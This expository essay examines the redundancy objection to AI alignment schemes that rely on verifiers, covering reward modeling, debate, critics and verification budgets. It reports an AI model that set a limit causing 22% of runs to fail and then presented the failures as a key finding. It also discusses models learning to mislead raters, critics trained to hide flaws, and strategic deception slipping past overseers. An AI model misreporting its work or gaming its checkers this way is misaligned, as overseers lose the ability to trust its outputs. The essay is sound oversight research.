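# The redundancy objection to alignment schemes that depend on cheap verification

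## How AI systems are trained against a checker

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents partly by having a person or a program rate their answers, then adjusting the systems to make well-rated answers more likely. The result can only be as good as the ratings. AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers have proposed several schemes for keeping ratings reliable as AI systems take on work that people find hard to assess. Each scheme still depends on some way to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The redundancy objection is that such a scheme is unnecessary where this checking is easy and reliable, and fails where it is not.

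### The training loop

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Those probabilities are determined by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict vast amounts of existing writing. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it rewards likely text, which can be wrong. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, rewards answers according to a score meant to measure their quality.

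Suppose a model is asked for a program that converts dates from one format to another, and it writes eight different programs. A checker runs each one on some sample dates and scores it 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. If two programs pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing program scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each passing program more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing program less probable, with a weight of 0.25. It repeats this process for many thousands of requests.

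In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that maximize the expected score E[R(x, y)], where x is a request, y is an answer that the model produces and R is the score. In the simplest algorithms of this family, each sampled answer pushes θ in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y, b is the average score, and ∇ gives the change in θ that raises the log probability fastest. The quality of the answer affects the update only through R. If a program passes because it contains a lookup table of the sample dates, R is still 1, and the algorithm reinforces the lookup table just as it would a working converter.

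### Where the score comes from

Automatic checks need very few resources per answer, fewer than any other source of feedback, and they give the same verdict every time. For code, the usual check is a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. For mathematics, it may be an answer key or a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. These checks have a narrow scope. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement has been proved, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

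When no such program can grade the answers, developers pay people to rate them, typically by asking which of two answers is better. Training on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human rating is slow and expensive compared with the rest of the training loop, so a limited number of ratings has to guide training on a much larger number of answers.

Developers can also have another language model read the answer, often alongside a list of criteria that people wrote, and return a score. The model can grade an essay as easily as a program, and doing so takes only some computation. To find out whether its scores are right, someone has to compare at least a sample of them with something more trustworthy. In practice developers mix these sources, for instance by running tests to see whether code works and asking a model whether it is readable.

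### A program and a policy report

In all of these arrangements, the generator is the system that produces the answers, and the verifier is whatever finally decides whether an answer counts as good. The ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the method under test. The checking budget, written B, is the time, money or computation available to check one answer.

A language model can generate both the date converter and a long report on whether a city should charge drivers for entering its center. The program's verifier is a test suite that runs in, say, three seconds. The report's verifier is a transport economist who needs a week to trace the sources, rerun the traffic estimates and consider what the report leaves out. At those rates, checking 100,000 programs takes one computer about three and a half days, while checking 100,000 reports takes about two thousand years of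 expert work. A developer who wants to train on reports will therefore cut the budget, perhaps to twenty minutes each. In that time the economist can catch a false citation or an arithmetic error, but probably not a bad assumption deep in the traffic model. The verifier's accuracy thus depends on B, and a claim that someone "can check" an answer means little without a stated budget.

The checker's verdict can also differ from the ground truth, even for code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with tests to grade the solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers, who did not know which changes came from an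 AI, would have rejected roughly half of the passing ones, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figure does not measure what current agents can do with a reviewer's help.

The adjustment for inconsistency was large. METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them, so expert review is also a noisy proxy for the ground truth. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from open-source projects are sometimes too strict because their writers meant them to confirm one particular change, not every valid solution. METR checked a small sample for such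 wrongful rejections and found them in 1 of 27 problems.

### Cheap and expensive checking

The date converter takes more work to write than to test, and many tasks are like this. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some take more work to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

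People can sometimes make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Once a developer has written a good test suite, checking each later program takes little effort. Writing tests that cover the important cases takes skill, but the developer does it once instead of once per program.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely reflects quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. The date converter has the first three, and the fourth if its tests are good. The traffic report perhaps has the last, since an economist could rank several reports, though slowly. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from these properties. It states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every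 task that is solvable and easy to verify.

Wei supports the law by noting that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that most of those were easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record contains few failures on hard-to-check work to weigh against the successes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares the same bias to searching under the streetlight, because a benchmark has to run quickly and automatically, which restricts it to clean, closed-ended tasks.

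"Hard to check" also covers several different problems. The traffic report is expensive to check, some of its forecasts can't be confirmed or refuted for years, and two competent economists may disagree about whether shorter journeys justify the cost to poorer drivers. More money helps with the expense but does little to resolve the disagreement. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual division of tasks into easy and hard to verify to a division of birds into ravens and non-ravens.

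### How much faster AI has improved where checking is automatic

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of AI ability. Progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. They made a one-off jump on the three measures and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

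The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though a computer can score it too. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. There is also little data from before reasoning models. If Epoch AI is right about the training, an automatic check makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to train on that kind of task.

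Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on software engineering, gives a larger figure. It estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which they succeed half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the post estimates a horizon in March 2026 of between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's standard set of tasks. These are one researcher's estimates, based on demonstrations and his own trials. He had previously expected the horizon to be about 4 times as long.

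In his explanation, an easy check helps in two ways. Developers can train against it, and an agent can use it while working. The agent writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and continues, so a mistake along the way seldom ruins the result. He thinks this second use matters a great deal. By his account, tasks that only the developers can check during training are much closer in difficulty to hard-to-check tasks than to those an agent can check for itself.

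Recent results are weaker on work that needs judgment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their own research organization and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean that the organization could hand the task over. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The following month, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains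 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results measure how good the models are, but there is much less evidence on how quickly they improve. In METR's study of code changes, scores by the maintainers' standard rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on the tests. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. By contrast, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models from three years on one research-reproduction task and found steady partial progress that a verdict of "useful" or "not useful" would have hidden. It seems clear that AI is now much stronger on automatically checkable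 work. It has probably improved faster there too, but nobody has measured the difference well.

### Why checking runs short

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrates the difficulty with a graph of two lines. The hardest task that AI can attempt rises in difficulty as AI progresses, while the hardest task that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly flat. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross, because beyond it raters can no longer tell which of two answers deserves the higher score.

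Training makes this worse. Errors that raters notice lower the score and become rarer, but errors they miss go unpenalized, and training reinforces those that make the answer look better. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, it is well documented that RLHF can reward models for misleading their evaluators. A system trained on twenty-minute reviews of its traffic reports may learn to produce immaculate citations and confident summaries without improving the reports' traffic models.

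Scalable oversight methods aim to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Most of them use AI to help with the checking. Leike gives the example of a model that has written a large body of code with subtle bugs that a human reviewer would probably miss. A second model points to a line and supplies an input on which the code goes wrong. Confirming that specific failure is far easier than searching for it, so the reviewer can check more with the same effort. The reviewer can rely on a confirmed bug regardless of who found it, but if the second model reports nothing, the code may be sound or the model may have missed something.

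Researchers testing whether such help works also have few ways to check the answers. Leike would like to test it on realistic tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate unaided but have a known ground truth. Such tasks are scarce almost by definition. One way around this is to plant a known flaw in a good answer and see whether reviewers find it more often with help than without.

Five families of proposals recur in this field, and each depends on a verifier of its own:

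- Reward modeling trains a model to predict human ratings and uses its predictions as the score, so it depends on the people who gave the ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on the labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform its labels, and the verifier is that weaker supervisor.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants and then trains a new assistant to imitate the whole arrangement, which depends on the person's judgment of the small questions and of how the answers fit together.
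- Debate sets two models to argue for competing answers in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, who is the verifier.
- Market schemes pay models for beliefs that prove accurate, and depend on settlement, the rule and the evidence that decide who gets paid.

In every case, the raters, supervisor, judge or settlement rule could have been used without the scheme. Evaluating each proposal therefore means establishing which answers the verifier can judge correctly with the scheme, at a given checking budget, that it would have got wrong alone.

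## The redundancy objection and the main replies

All five families of schemes depend on a verifier, and the redundancy objection turns that dependence into a dilemma:

1. A scheme's verdicts are only as reliable as the verifier's judgments behind them.
2. For any kind of answer, the verifier either can tell good from bad or cannot.
3. If it can, developers can use its verdicts directly, and the scheme is unnecessary.
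4. If it cannot, its mistakes pass into the scheme's verdicts, and the scheme fails.

It follows that every scheme is either unnecessary or broken. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The premises look doubtful in two ways. First, "can tell" ignores the time and effort that checking takes. The economist who finds the bad assumption in a traffic report after a week will miss it in twenty minutes. Second, a verifier who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge a smaller question that bears on it. In Leike's example of the subtle bug, the reviewer would probably never have found the bug but can confirm it once a critic (a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer and reports them) points it out. Because the critic does the searching, the reviewer's weakness at searching does not affect the verdict.

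### Three zones

Unaided accuracy, A0(B), is how often the verifier is right when it works alone with budget B for each answer. Aided accuracy, AS(B), is how often the same verifier is right at the same budget when it uses scheme S. The scheme's added value is the difference, AS(B) − A0(B). A scheme that reaches the same accuracy on a smaller budget also adds value. B has to include all the resources the scheme uses, such as computation and the time the verifier spends reading its output. Otherwise a scheme may look good only because it uses more resources.

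A scheme is redundant where A0(B) is already high, because it has little left to improve, and useless where A0(B) is low and AS(B) is no higher. There may be cases in between where the verifier does badly alone and better with help. The strong form of the redundancy objection holds that there are never any such cases.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 traffic reports, half of them with a serious error, and hires economists to accept or reject each one. A critic lists the steps in a report that it finds most doubtful, along with the relevant passages from the sources. These invented figures show how the critic's value could depend on the time available:

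| Time per report | Economist alone, A0(B) | Economist with critic, AS(B) | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60% | 60% | none |
| 4 hours | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 24 hours | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 40 hours | 95% | 95% | none |

An economist with twenty minutes per report has no time to follow up the criticisms, and one with forty hours finds nearly everything herself. When economists have four hours per report, the critic cuts wrong verdicts from 250 to 100. Without it, they would need 24 hours per report to do as well, so the critic saves 20 hours per report, or 20,000 hours over the whole set.

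A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. The 250 wrong verdicts might be 200 bad reports accepted and 50 good ones rejected, and the critic might reduce these to 60 and 40. A city that fears acting on a bad report would care mostly about the fall from 200 to 60. Accuracy also depends on which reports the economists see. If the developer trains the report writer against their verdicts, its errors will shift towards the kinds the economists miss, and their accuracy may fall below last year's 90%.

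### Extension and relocation

Even a large added value does not show where the gain comes from. A scheme extends oversight when it produces reliable verdicts on answers that the verifier could not judge alone within budget, relying only on assumptions that are easier to check than those answers. It relocates oversight when its gain depends on another judgment or assumption that is as hard to check as the original answer.

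The critic in the example could do either. When it raises no doubts about a step, the economist can trust that step only if the critic would have reported a flaw there. The developer may be able to test this with little effort by planting errors in sound reports and counting how many the critic reports. If the planted errors resemble real ones, a critic that catches them extends the economist's oversight. But if the developer trained the critic and the report writer together, and the critic learned not to report certain flaws, planted errors of other kinds would not reveal this. The economist would then have to judge the critic's honesty, and if that is as hard as judging the traffic model, the critic has only replaced one hard task with another.

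### Who has made the objection

No single text sets out the whole dilemma. Parts of it appear in online discussions among alignment researchers, usually in arguments about narrower questions.

A close version of the objection comes from a comment on whether people could outsource alignment research to AI. The commenter first argued that a buyer without expertise can outsource any achievable task by splitting it into parts with results that are easy to verify and offering a good enough reward for each. For example, President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organization that landed astronauts on the moon, because someone who cannot design a rocket can still see whether the landing succeeded. The commenter then argued that it hardly matters whether people or AI systems produce alignment solutions if there is a reliable way to verify them, and that nobody could trust a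 solution from either if there isn't.

This argument assumes that people's ability to verify is fixed. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher whose essay prompted the comment, replied that people can verify more as they understand alignment better. In the notation above, A0(B) rises with the verifier's expertise. Alignment schemes are meant to provide another way to increase what people can verify, and the comment does not show that they can't.

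Another commenter dismissed amplified oversight, another name for scalable oversight, as "RLHF with extra steps" that make it harder to tell whether the result will succeed. This complaint is about RLHF itself. The commenter thought that RLHF hides bad behavior without making a model care about what people want, and that more elaborate feedback would do the same. The commenter would have been more interested if RLHF worked well and its only flaw were that answers had become too complex for people to rate, which concedes that a scheme could have added value in that case.

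The same commenter also distrusted using an earlier AI model, supposedly already aligned, to judge a newer one, because the new model would be at most as well aligned as its judge, and probably less. A researcher who had worked on the approach replied that the new model could turn out better or worse aligned than its judge, since a more powerful model is better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on those. Neither had a measurement to support their view. Whoever is right, a developer who uses an AI judge has to establish that the judge is trustworthy, so using one may only move the verification problem from the new model to the judge.

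Leike, who has worked on such schemes for years, accepts part of the dilemma. In another discussion he wrote that if people could tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accepted a bad one, reward modeling should in principle be enough to train a first AI system that does useful alignment research, though not to solve alignment for good. He thought it unlikely that people judge proposals that well, so he relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

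Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about biased judges bears on the other part of the dilemma, where the verifier's mistakes pass into the scheme.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's weaker claim is a version of a common slogan, that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) he supports it with examples from sport, consumer products and academic reviewing. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

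That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistake. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, where the reviewers' decision is the standard of success. Judging whether the paper is true or useful is harder and may take more than 12 hours.

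Wentworth thinks much of the slogan's appeal comes from a biased choice of problems. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP, roughly, for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most of them believe that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their solutions are quick to check but not quick to find. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As Wentworth summarizes it, checking is easier than generating among problems for which checking is easy, which is a much less impressive claim.

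He also gives a case in which generating a solution is easier than checking one. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, replies that the person who asked for the program does not have to deal with arbitrary programs. If they receive a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, they can send it back and ask for something simpler. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one.

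The customer can also ask for evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given number is the product of two primes can be very hard. If the person who made the number has to supply the two factors, the check becomes easy. The halting example shows that some answers are impossible to check, but not that anyone has to accept them.

### Answers that look good and are not

Refusing uncheckable answers only works if the verifier recognizes them. Wentworth further objects that someone trying to deceive a verifier will look for answers that seem easy to check but hide a flaw. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano responds that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including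 an error carried the same penalty. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

Even a low rate of false acceptance can leave about half of the accepted proposals bad. Suppose a model writes 100,000 proposals, 1% of them good, and the reviewers accept 10% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. They would then accept 100 good proposals and 99 bad ones. Leike has pointed out that computation can compensate for good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject, because the model can write more. But a longer run also produces more bad proposals that reviewers accept, so the proportion stays the same. Training on the reviewers' verdicts would make the proportion worse if the model learned how to get bad proposals accepted.

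Christiano replies that people can use AI to look for the hidden flaws. He says it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after someone pointed it out. He asked for counterexamples, such as flaws that take great expertise or 100 hours to confirm.

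Wentworth replied that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them if they existed. Christiano answered that people could look for them where the ground truth is available, as in computer security, where someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano has the better argument here, because software offers many chances to observe flaws that are hard to confirm, and Wentworth did not give an example of one.

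The argument is narrower than it may seem, though. It gives the verifier a good reason to reject code when a critic finds a hole, but, as with Leike's bug, a much weaker reason to accept it when the critic finds none. Code also suits the argument because anyone can run the program to settle a dispute, whereas a flaw in a traffic forecast might not show for ten years.

Leike describes a case in which even this help is missing. If developers worry that an AI has hidden something dangerous in code it wrote, they can't run the code to test it until they have reviewed it. He suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

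Rejecting answers that people cannot check also means losing some good ones. Leike imagines a model that writes code based on an intuition that a certain number is prime, but cannot give evidence for it. Reviewers would have to reject the code even if the intuition were right, and might have to use something far less efficient. He calls this kind of loss an alignment tax. The loss could be greater in a case he takes from researchers who study how to get AI systems to report everything they know. In their scenario, a model designs a drug by predicting its effects in the body but cannot explain why the drug works. People could not judge its safety without human trials, and the trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. People who reject what they cannot check would go without the drug, even if it were good.

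### Easier is not the same as cheap

Wentworth and Christiano partly disagree about what the slogan means. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes to Christiano the belief that checking is generally easy "in some sense". He replies that most objects in his house, if he researched them, would turn out to have flaws he had not noticed when he bought them. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research done by AI to have the same problem, since people who delegate it won't know what to look for.

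Christiano's claim, however, is comparative. Finding the faults in a refrigerator may take a week of research, but that is still far less work than building a better one. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that with enough research, anyone could find a way to improve almost any product, so the useful question is how much research that takes compared with the resources a buyer has.

The same distinction matters for the redundancy objection. Let G be the hours needed to produce an answer, V the hours needed to check it reliably, and B the hours available for checking. Christiano's slogan is that V is less than G, but a scheme is redundant only if V is no greater than B. Suppose a traffic report takes 400 hours to write and 40 to check, and the developer can spend only four hours checking it. Christiano's slogan would hold for this report, and so would Wentworth's complaint that people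 buy things without being able to judge them properly. A scheme could be useful in this case.

For some questions there may be no V at all. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He does not know how to specify a test for this, and a mathematical proof would not help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. Another commenter objected that this is not a problem in the complexity-theory sense, since nobody has defined what counts as a solution. That seems right, so theorems about P and NP cannot settle the dispute. A larger checking budget would help with such a question only if it helped people work out what they want.

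### Too many answers to check

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has given the most direct reply to the dilemma, although he was addressing how people think about scalable oversight in general. He thinks the more central situation is one in which people could judge any single action by an AI system if they investigated for long enough, but AI systems take too many actions for people to do this for all of them. People usually picture instead an AI system whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In the situation Shlegeris describes, the purpose of a scheme is to give better oversight with the same resources, or equally good oversight with fewer.

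In the traffic report example, the developer has 4,000 hours of economists' time. Each report needs forty hours, so all 1,000 would need 40,000. The economists can therefore judge any one report but not all of them, and the premise that a verifier either can or cannot judge a kind of answer does not cover this case. The critic raises their accuracy from 75% to 90% within the hours they have.

Shlegeris expects this to matter in practice because he thinks much of the risk will come from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape notice if the developer spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that the action would get past a review on an ordinary budget. Slow reviews also make an AI agent less useful if it has to wait for approval before a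 risky step, and some kinds of training work worse when verdicts arrive late.

A defender of the objection could answer that the developer should check a random sample thoroughly. The 4,000 hours would cover full checks of 100 reports, which would give a good estimate of how many of the 1,000 are bad. Those checks may also be enough for training. If larger models learn from fewer examples, as some evidence suggests, developers might do best with a small number of verdicts that each take many hours. But a sample does not reveal which of the other 900 reports are bad. If only one report in the set would do serious harm, there is a 90% chance that the sample misses it. So a scheme should have to beat the best unaided use of the same hours, including spot checks, and it has a real chance of doing so when the goal is to catch rare and harmful answers.

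By thoroughly checking a few answers, the developer can also measure how much the critic helps, comparing four-hour verdicts reached with and without it against forty-hour verdicts on the same reports. This comparison is impossible for answers that nobody could judge however much effort they spent. Shlegeris accepts that, for sufficiently subtle actions, oversight that would take too many resources is no different from oversight that is impossible.

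### The objection that remains

The strong form of the dilemma fails if even one scheme adds value at one realistic budget, and its premises don't rule that out. A weaker form survives. For a particular kind of work, the range of budgets where a scheme helps may be too narrow to matter, or the gain within that range may depend on something just as hard to check as the work itself.

Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he and his colleagues at Anthropic focused their scalable oversight research on hard, fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels, so methods that help a verifier reason don't help either. If he is right, those tasks lie in the useless zone, where AS(B) is no better than A0(B). Reasoning might help on other fuzzy tasks, but the team would have trouble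 showing this without labels.

High average accuracy may also not be enough. Wentworth argues that a single property can prevent people from handing alignment over to AI if it is both necessary for survival and hard to verify. One of his candidates is whether a system is strategically deceiving people. A scheme that got 99% of verdicts right could still fail if the verdict on deception was among the 1% it got wrong. Another participant in that discussion replied that developers can learn from the simpler kinds of deception they catch, then study the subtler kinds or change how they train. That would help if the subtle kinds resemble the simple ones, which someone would have to check.

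The weaker objection has to be judged separately for each scheme. Its force depends on what the scheme adds, at the same budget, to the verdicts its verifier would have reached alone, and on what people must now trust instead of their own judgment of the answer.

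## Reward modeling: training a model to imitate the checker

Reward modeling replaces most of a verifier's ratings with predictions of them. The developer collects a limited number of human judgments, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then trains the generator to score well with the reward model. RLHF usually works this way. Leike claims that reward modeling would be enough if the ratings were reliable, but this leaves open what reward modeling adds to the ratings.

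### From ratings to a score

Suppose economists compare pairs of traffic reports and pick the better one after twenty minutes. Developers usually assume that each answer y to a request x has a quality r(x, y), and that the choice depends on the difference in quality. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β))

The number β measures how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, a report that is one point better wins 73% of its comparisons, and one that is two points better wins 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any report, including ones no economist has read.

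The last step is to optimize the generator against those scores. Reinforcement learning is one way to do this. A simpler way is best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers often limit how far the answers may drift from those of the original generator, π₀. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the answers of the new generator, π. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new generator favors answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100.

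### What the reward model adds

Reward modeling mainly saves labor. If economists spend twenty minutes on each comparison, 5,000 comparisons take about 1,700 hours. If the training run then needs scores for a million reports, economists working at the same rate would need about 330,000 hours, while the reward model needs only computation. This saving adds value even if the reward model is never more accurate than the economists.

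The reward model may be somewhat more accurate than a single economist, because careless mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over many comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added random noise that reversed about a third of their 300,000 comparisons. The quality of the selected answers still rose with the number of comparisons, much as it did without the noise.

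Errors that the raters share do not cancel out. If twenty-minute reviews favor confident summaries over sound traffic models, a reward model that predicts those reviews well will too. More such ratings only make the model imitate the reviews more closely. To get correct scores on reports that the economists misjudge, the developer has to improve the ratings, for example by giving raters a critic or by using recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people rate harder ones.

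### A cheap check does not find the answer

A verifier only judges answers, so even if developers can use a good one directly, as the redundancy objection holds, something still has to find an answer worth accepting. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a verifier can help with this search. In the paper's setting, a generator must write a string that satisfies a given constraint, one symbol at a time. An ordinary verifier checks the finished string, while a process verifier checks an unfinished string and determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the constraint.

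In the simplest example, the generator picks each symbol, 0 or 1, at random, and the only acceptable string is D zeros. If the verifier checks only finished strings, the generator needs 2^D attempts on average, each D symbols long. A perfect process verifier rejects each wrong symbol immediately, so the generator needs about two tries per position, or 2D in total. For a string of 20 symbols, the generator therefore produces about 40 symbols instead of about 21 million.

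Botta and colleagues also prove that generation can be intractable even when finished answers are easy to check. Their example is a version of the knapsack problem in which the generator must choose numbers from a list of D whole numbers so that they add up exactly to a target. Anyone can check a proposed choice by adding it up, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means a fast general method would also give fast solutions to every problem in NP. With a perfect process verifier, though, the generator could go through the list one number at a time, use the verifier to check whether including the number or leaving it out could still lead to a solution, and finish after at most 2D checks.

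So a verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable, and searching against it is not redundant. In the knapsack case, however, the process verifier has to determine whether a partial choice can be completed. Before the first choice, this means determining whether the problem has any solution, which is also NP-hard. The theorem shows how useful such a verifier would be but leaves open how to build one.

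In practice, process verifiers are trained models that make mistakes. Botta and colleagues trained a small one to spot errors in sequences of brackets, and let the generator go back and rewrite when the verifier flagged an error. On prompts chosen because the generator had failed on them, the share of correct completions rose from 33% to as much as 92%. On 10,000 new prompts of an unfamiliar kind, errors fell only from 240 to 179. In a more practical task, writing tests for a Python function, the share of requested tests that were correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%, which could be due to chance.

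### When good answers are rare

In the earlier example, about half of the accepted alignment proposals were bad, largely because so few proposals were good to begin with. The same arithmetic applies to any verifier. Let p be the share of candidates that are good. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are good, called precision, is then

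TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

Take a verifier with a TPR of 95%, and suppose that it checks 100,000 candidates:

| Good candidates | FPR | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The same verifier accepts mostly good answers in the first row and mostly bad ones in the second. Accepting every good candidate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false positives helps much more, so *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) prioritizes precision when many candidates are available.

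Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives cap the accuracy of repeated sampling, however much computation the developer uses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates. Its chance of success is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, multiplied by the precision. In the second row of the table, 10,000 candidates would almost certainly include a good one, but the system would pick a good one only 9% of the time. The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting one is also large in practice. With repeated sampling on a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

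Verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of checking twice. If their mistakes were independent, requiring two acceptances would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and raise precision in the rare case from 9% to 90%. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on the benchmark MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges could even lower precision there, because it increased false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This did not happen on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

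Actual error rates can also be much higher than 1%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an AI verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In a different test, another model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

The same arithmetic applies when the rare thing is an error. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested systems that flag invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent verifier would be right, so someone would have to check about six flags to find one invented citation.

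This is a problem for oversight because developers most want help on difficult tasks, where good answers are likely to be rare. A verifier that looks accurate on ordinary tasks may be nearly useless on these.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

The error rates depend on the task and on which model wrote the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, all with known answers. They studied generative verifiers, language models that write out their reasoning about an answer before judging it correct or incorrect. Each of the 15 models both generated answers and verified them.

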